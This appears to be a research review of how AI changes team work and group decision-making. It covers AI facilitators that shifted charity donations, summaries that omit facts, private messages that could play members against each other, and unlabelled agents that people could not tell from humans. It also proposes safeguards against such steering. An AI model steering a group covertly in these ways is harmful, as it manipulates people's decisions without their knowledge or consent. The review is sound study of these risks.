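The main result is that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This is good evidence that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to a one-day task, but it isn't evidence that AI improves teams. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

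Adding a second person raised the quality of the work by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. The colleague and the AI therefore seem to have contributed much the same thing, probably knowledge of the other specialist's field. When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, and this difference disappeared with AI. A second person may still help produce the best proposals, since pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce one in the top 10%, although that difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

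AI also changed the proposals that pairs wrote. Without it, they tended to be either clearly technical or clearly commercial, perhaps because one partner dominated. With it, they were more evenly spread between the two. The researchers take this as a sign that AI helped the partners contribute more equally. But the balance could also have come from the AI, which wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals, so it doesn't prove that the partners pooled what they knew.

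People without AI were better at recognising their own best idea. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the best of the five about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time, whether they worked alone or in pairs. The researchers suggest that AI may affirm ideas that a colleague would object to. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because they had better ideas to choose from.

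In another field experiment, published in 2025, Ju and Aral had more than 2,000 people make advertisements for a think tank, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI produced more advertisements per person and better text, while pairs of people produced better images. A human pair contains two workers, so it can make fewer advertisements per person but more in total. For example, if two people make ten advertisements and one person with an AI makes eight, the person with the AI has made 60% more per person. The experiment compares an AI partner with a human one, so it can't show what happens when an AI joins two people who already work together.

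Neither experiment followed a team long enough to show whether its transactive memory changed. At Procter & Gamble, randomly assigned pairs worked together for one day. A commercial specialist who gets technical answers from an AI may do very well that day but may never learn which researcher to call when the AI is wrong.

### When work changes hands

The longer a project lasts, the more a team depends on records of what it has agreed. An AI depends on them even more because it usually misses the conversations around them. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work develops. They describe a cycle in which people build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart as things change, and then have to rebuild it. They base this on their study of two small teams and on their own work at Microsoft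 Research.

In a scientific team, an AI agent asked the members questions one at a time before it wrote any analysis code. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which revealed a disagreement they could then discuss. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements was never recorded in the agent's files. When one specialist passed AI-written code to another, the recipient could often see what the code did but not why the team had wanted it that way.

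Members of a machine-learning team rebuilt their shared understanding at regular meetings. Between meetings, they sometimes thought they agreed on a goal but interpreted it differently. AI agents made these differences harder to notice because they added so much code and analysis that no one person could understand it all. The researchers' own workspace had too much documentation instead. It held transcripts of 186 meetings, but the agents looked first at the written goals, which often stayed the same after the team's thinking had changed.

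If every handoff preserved 80% of the reasons behind a decision, about half would be left after three handoffs. An AI could then follow the instructions it receives and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the prototype team writes in its plan to order an unpainted casing because the prototype is for testing. Someone copies the instruction into a task list without the reason, and a week later the team decides to take the prototype to the trade fair. The AI that handles the orders can't tell from the list that the instruction is out of date.

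Lindley and colleagues propose that systems prompt a check at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to reverse or would spread to other people's work. Handing a task to someone else is often such a moment. The researchers don't recommend recording everything, because people would have to read it, or checking every small difference, because specialists can often work well with different views. Nobody has tested whether these prompts help, and a system that asked too often would interrupt people just as a badly timed coach does. But asking the designer whether the prototype is still for testing takes a few seconds, and is probably worth doing before the AI orders a casing that the supplier won't take back.

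## How can an AI shift what a group decides?

Steering means shifting what a group decides, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, before it orders the casing, an AI could ask the team "Is the prototype still for testing?" or "Should the casing look good enough for the trade fair?" Both questions are reasonable, but the second is more likely to change the team's plans. An AI can steer a group without saying anything false, by recommending an answer, choosing what a summary keeps, deciding whom to prompt, sending members different private messages, or joining the discussion as several participants.

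### Recommending an answer

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether groups resist bad advice better than individuals, as we might expect since any member can object. The study compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, as in the devil's-advocate experiment. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used, and each group had to agree on one answer.

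| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Went along with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals wasn't statistically significant. If the same rates held for other AIs, groups would be more accurate than individuals with any AI that was right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right for 57% of the defendants in the experiment, close to that threshold.

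Having to agree may explain part of the difference. Suppose three people each independently side with the AI 60% of the time. A majority will side with it 65% of the time. If they instead need a unanimous answer and let the AI settle every disagreement, they will reject its answer only when all three do, so they will follow it 94% of the time. The groups' 73% is between these two figures. In the chat logs, some groups did use the AI as a tiebreaker ("let's just go with the machine"), and others began their discussion with its prediction.

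However, no groups worked without the AI, so groups might have agreed with COMPAS more often even without relying on it. Groups were also fairer in one respect. They were 1.8 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, compared with 14 points for people working alone.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. In the study, 22 students working alone and six groups of four worked on 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Groups switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one less often than individuals did. Groups solved 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals.

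This experiment is very small, but the difference between the tasks offers a plausible explanation. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend. The choice of a city and the choice of a professor differed in the same way. So groups may be easier to mislead than individuals when nobody can demonstrate the right answer, though not on every task.

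Teams can also be hard to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering game in which each team could consult two AIs. Teams that began with a right answer dropped it for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When both AIs agreed on the wrong answer, the rate rose to more than 10%.

### Choosing what to repeat

An AI can steer a group without recommending anything. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities, talked by text for five minutes, and then each member proposed a split. The researchers donated $7,200 to the charities based on these proposals, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

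In the larger of two studies, 225 groups did one round without AI and one with each of two AI facilitators, both run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other looked for problems in the discussion, such as agreement without reasons, and tried to fix them. Neither significantly increased agreement, which was already high. But groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summarising facilitator than without AI, and 5.5 points less with the other one. For a charity that would otherwise receive a third of the money, a 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of its share.

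In the transcripts, facilitators often restated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which may explain how this happened. If one person suggests 50, 40 and 10, and the AI repeats those numbers in its recap, the others may start to argue from them. Parisi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they describe the whole analysis of steering as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they could make 18 comparisons, so a few small differences might arise by chance. The two shifts reported here would remain significant after a standard correction for that, since both had p-values below 0.001. They weren't necessarily mistakes, because there is no right way to divide money among good causes, but nobody had asked for them.

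A summary can also steer a group by what it omits. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that included only the inspection results would be true but could still change the group's decision.

The experiments used only AI agents. After each discussion, a program summarised what the agents had said, and a language model made the decision from that summary. Each task had five facts that favoured the best option, three that favoured a rival and four that were irrelevant. A summary that kept all three facts for the rival but only two of the five for the best option would therefore favour the rival.

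The obvious rules for choosing which facts to keep did not reliably prevent this. Keeping the relevant facts helped on average, but facts that favour a rival option are relevant too. In the hidden profile tasks, where the facts for the best option were private and the facts for the rival were shared, even a perfect relevance filter did 23 to 31 points worse than keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned. But keeping the rarest facts was no better overall than choosing at random, because a fact that only one member knows is not always important.

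Imel and colleagues also found that the deciding model gave extra weight to facts marked as coming from several agents. When they removed the labels showing who had said what, accuracy in that same arrangement rose by 13 to 24 points. People might react similarly to being told "three of you mentioned the price, and one mentioned the casing", but nobody tested this on them.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about public issues and found that their summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. The size of the problem is uncertain because a specially trained model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48.

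### Deciding who speaks and who hears what

An AI facilitator can bias a discussion even if it only invites people to speak. Suppose the engineer knows two facts against ordering the prototype now, the designer knows two in favour, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact. On average, the team will hear 0.6 facts on each side. If the AI invites only the engineer, and this doubles her chance of mentioning each fact to 60%, the team will hear an average of 1.2 facts against and 0.6 in favour.

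An AI can shift a group's decision without anyone intending it. A rule to prompt whoever has said least will favour the side with the quieter members, even if the AI has misread their silence. That may well be an improvement if the louder side was dominating, but it still affects the result. Such prompts are also common. In the professor experiment, Córdova and colleagues report that about three in five members of groups with a public facilitator received at least one.

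Private messages are harder for a group to check because each person sees only their own. An AI could tell the designer that the manager seems flexible about the date and tell the manager the same about the designer. Each message might be a fair reading, but together they could lead both people to hold out for more concessions.

Developers can restrict what the AI says in private. The AI in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) helps people think about their own views and is instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise anyone's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. These rules are sensible for one conversation, but the AI could still treat people differently across conversations. For example, it could ask an engineer for evidence and a designer only for feelings, and someone would have to compare the messages to notice.

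### Several AIs in one discussion

People treat agreement as evidence, so an AI can have more influence if it appears as several participants. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that several agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, although a group of five also drove more people away from the agents' position. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs. Small panels improved people's accuracy more than a single AI did, but larger panels didn't improve it any more. When a panel agreed strongly, people relied on it too much.

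Agreement among AIs often deserves less weight than agreement among people. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right 98% of the time when they all agree. If the advisers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, their agreement is right only 80% of the time. A team that sees three names in the chat may treat the copies as independent.

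In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as AI agents make up more of a group. All 24 members of each group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each wrote one sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Higher scores earned more money. There was no right answer, so the group could settle on any description. The people knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many or which.

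Consensus strength is the average similarity in meaning among the members' descriptions in the last round, as measured by a language model. Identical descriptions would score 1.

| AI agents | People | Consensus strength | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

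When there were three agents, they seemed to move toward the people's way of describing the figure, and the group agreed more than people did on their own. With eight or twelve agents, people moved toward the agents more than the agents moved toward them, but not far enough for the group to converge. With 18, the group converged again, this time on the agents' way of describing the figure.

The descriptions also changed. The group with three agents often used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 typically used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale where 1 means a vivid comparison with something real, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Agreement was strong within both groups, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the change.

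### Why the agents had so much influence

The agents all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted. They also changed less from round to round. In the group with eight agents, each person would meet an agent in about 14 of the 40 rounds, but would meet each of the other 15 people fewer than two times. People therefore kept encountering similar descriptions from the agents and more varied ones from each other. The agents didn't have to persuade anyone, because people were rewarded for matching their partners and the agents' description was the easiest to predict.

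Chen and colleagues report that the agents, a third of the group, contributed 60.7% of the final shared vocabulary. Their formula adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean that agents and people had equal influence per member. A score of 60.7% means that each agent used the words that lasted about 1.5 times as often as each person did in the first few rounds after a word appeared. Without the adjustment, the agents' share would be roughly 44%, which is more than a third but not a majority.

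The researchers separately estimated who had introduced the ideas behind the words, such as seeing the figure as an animal or as a set of shapes. With eight agents, the agents' influence on ideas was about 0.6 times their influence on words. When agents made up 50% or 75% of the group, their influence on ideas exceeded their influence on words.

To test whether stubbornness caused the agents' influence, the researchers repeated the eight-agent condition but told the agents to keep their wording stable. Consensus fell by a further 9.6%, and the ratio of influence on ideas to influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When the researchers told the agents to copy their partners instead, the ratio fell to 0.34 and consensus did not change significantly. So stubborn agents can shape a group's ideas while making it harder for the group to agree.

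A smaller model from the same family was less consistent from round to round and also had less influence. With eight agents using this model, consensus rose to 0.725. The drop at a third depends on the model as well as the number of agents, so it does not establish 33% as a general danger point.

A more serious limit is that the experiment's 127 people were exactly enough for one group in each of its eight conditions. The reported p-values come from comparing members who had spent 40 rounds influencing one another, so they don't measure how much two groups with the same mix would differ by chance. At the extremes, one group had only three agents and another had only six people. All the agents came from one model family, Qwen2.5-VL, which is well behind current models.

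The task was also arbitrary, since people have little stake in what a tangram is called. They would probably resist a new description more if it threatened their budget. But teams settle on names without much thought. If several agents write most of a project's documents and all call the prototype a "validation unit", people may start using the phrase too, and they may gradually stop planning for the trade fair.

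### Teammates without a label

People who don't know that an AI is in their group can't account for its influence, and they may not be able to tell that it is there. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into three-member text chats as ordinary teammates. The 786 participants ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story together, and only afterwards judged whether each teammate was human.

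Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also called 27.6% of their human teammates AI, so they did no better than chance. Familiarity with AI didn't help. People paid attention to signs such as quick replies and smooth wording, which were only weakly related to who was human. The conversations contained better clues, since software could distinguish the AI teammates from the humans very accurately.

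Trust depended much more on how the AI behaved. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57 on average, compared with 4.87 for contrarian agents and 5.47 for human teammates. Yan and colleagues did not report whether the agents changed what groups decided, but this pattern would favour an AI that gains people's trust by agreeing with them before it pushes for anything.

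AI participants can also make a discussion better. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed topics in nine online threads over four days. Without AI, 63% of contributors got no reply. This fell to 27% with ordinary AI agents and to 21% with agents whose personas were based on real people. The students' own comments also became more varied, with an average similarity of about 0.3 instead of 0.4. Some of the extra replies probably came from the AI, and nine threads is a small sample. Still, this is evidence that an AI participant doesn't have to narrow a discussion, even though the agents' comments in simulations were much more alike than people's.

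### What a label costs

Telling people that a message comes from an AI lets them give it less weight. In the tangram experiment, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. The effect seemed to reverse in the group with 18 agents, but that result comes from only six people.

This discount is a problem because it applies to anyone labelled as AI, even a human. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people in a bargaining game. In each of ten rounds, three players had 12 points to divide, and any two could agree on a split that left out the third. The game labelled each player "Human" or "AI". All the players were human and couldn't see their own label, so the label could affect results only through how others treated them.

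In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled Human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). They were part of fewer final agreements (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share when they were included. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted, so checking only that everyone has agreed would miss the disadvantage.

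Among players who learned that the AIs were acting on behalf of people, the gap was only slightly smaller, at £0.148 per round instead of £0.160, although the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from knowing this. If the engineer sends an AI to negotiate her share of the budget, she may therefore get less because of her colleagues' attitude to AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar disadvantage for juniors whose objections were relayed by an AI.

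Hiding the AI would avoid these problems, but people would then have no chance to be sceptical of it. A better label would distinguish the AI's own ideas from those it passes on for someone else. The bargaining results suggest that such a label alone may not be enough.

### When is the influence legitimate?

A facilitator that improves decisions has to change some of them, so steering isn't wrong in itself. Accurate decisions don't show that the steering was legitimate, since an AI could produce them by secretly giving everyone the right answer. No single definition of illegitimate steering fits all of these cases well, so it is more useful to ask several questions about an AI and see where the answers differ. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built is a good test case for these questions because it helped more groups agree on the right professor.

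One test of an AI's influence is whether members would still accept it if they knew about it. The public facilitator does fairly well because everyone could see all its messages, while the private version does worse because members couldn't see what it told the others. Members couldn't see the scores behind either version's messages. A stricter test, which nobody has run, would be to tell members in advance that the AI argues for a rival candidate when a group agrees quickly. They might then dismiss its objections as automatic, and the gain in accuracy could shrink.

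A disclosure test also misses some influence. The charity facilitators wrote their messages in full view, but a member could read every recap without noticing that the facilitator had made one person's numbers more prominent. The test can be too strict as well, since people may reject a useful fact just because an AI supplied it.

*Do members endorse the influence afterwards?* People rated the public facilitator as useful, so it probably passes this test. But some of its groups agreed on the wrong candidate, and unless someone told them so, they had little reason to be less satisfied than the other groups. In the tangram experiment, by contrast, asking members would have revealed a problem, because they agreed less with the final description when there were more agents. But in the charity experiment, people preferred the rounds with a facilitator and often said that it made the discussion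 more inclusive, even though speaking turns were no more equal and people spoke slightly less.

It would help to ask group members about the influence itself, for example: "The AI repeated one member's proposed split three times, and the final split was close to it. Are you comfortable with that?" This gives them something specific to judge, whereas it is easy to say yes to a general question like "Were you happy with the facilitator?"

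*Would the decision change if someone else had set up the AI?* The professor facilitator passes this test in one respect, because it had no information about the candidates and so could not favour one by name. But its designers chose to have the summaries count "exceptional" ratings. Suppose candidate A has four exceptional ratings and one good one, while candidate B has three exceptional and five good. A leads by four to three if the summary counts only exceptional ratings, but B leads by eight to five if it counts all ratings of good or better.

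In the experiment, the count followed the rule participants had learned, so it served their own goal. On a real hiring committee, with no such rule, a dean who configured the same software could influence who got the job without mentioning either candidate. The same facilitator could therefore be legitimate in the experiment but not on the committee.

For this test to have a good chance of detecting that a new configuration changes how often groups pick an option from 50% to 60%, a developer would need nearly 400 groups for each configuration. A team can't do that with its own meetings, though a developer could start with simulated discussions. A failed test doesn't prove wrongdoing. If the manager has the authority to set the criteria for spending, an AI that reflects those criteria is working as intended. Reflecting them is a problem if the manager lacks that authority, or if the others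 think the AI is neutral.

### What reduces the risk

One safeguard is to have a group reach its own view before it sees the AI's. In the logic puzzles, groups that did this were misled less often, but they also rejected more good advice and solved slightly fewer puzzles than groups that saw the AI's answer first (75% compared with 79%). The groups that formed their own view first had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two, so more time might have reduced the loss.

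A dissenting voice can also help. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to go along with a panel, while wide disagreement just confused people. An experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a devil's advocate argued with a group's AI, weakly supports the same idea. The dissenter should probably be a different model from the AI it challenges, since a copy may share its mistakes.

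Second opinions have a similar tradeoff. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Does More Advice Help?* that people who always saw a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less but also ignored more good advice. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided this drawback. These people were making decisions alone, whereas in a group someone has to be willing to ask in front of the others, and a junior member may not be.

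None of these safeguards covers summaries. The simplest way to protect those is to let each member correct the summary before the group uses it. The Habermas Machine's users could do this, and it seems to have given minorities more weight. A team could also leave out how many people made each point, although the evidence for that comes only from AI readers. For private messages, the AI could keep a log that members can read after the decision, with anything confidential removed. The log would not stop the AI from telling the designer and the manager different things, but they could find out afterwards.

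Labels are worth having despite their drawbacks, because people can't reliably spot an AI by themselves. Software could look for unlabelled agents, though agents built to avoid detection would be harder to find than those in the experiment. Inside a company, it is easier to control who can add an account to the chat. Chen and colleagues also suggest keeping the share of agents low when people want to set their own norms. This is sensible, but their evidence comes from one group with three agents.

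A company that runs many similar meetings could test for steering directly by switching the facilitator on for a random half of them. It would then compare what the groups decide, as well as how satisfied they are and how often they agree. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations only because they looked at each charity separately. If teams with the AI approved noticeably fewer prototypes, the company would know that the AI was affecting the decision, and could then ask whether anyone had wanted that effect.
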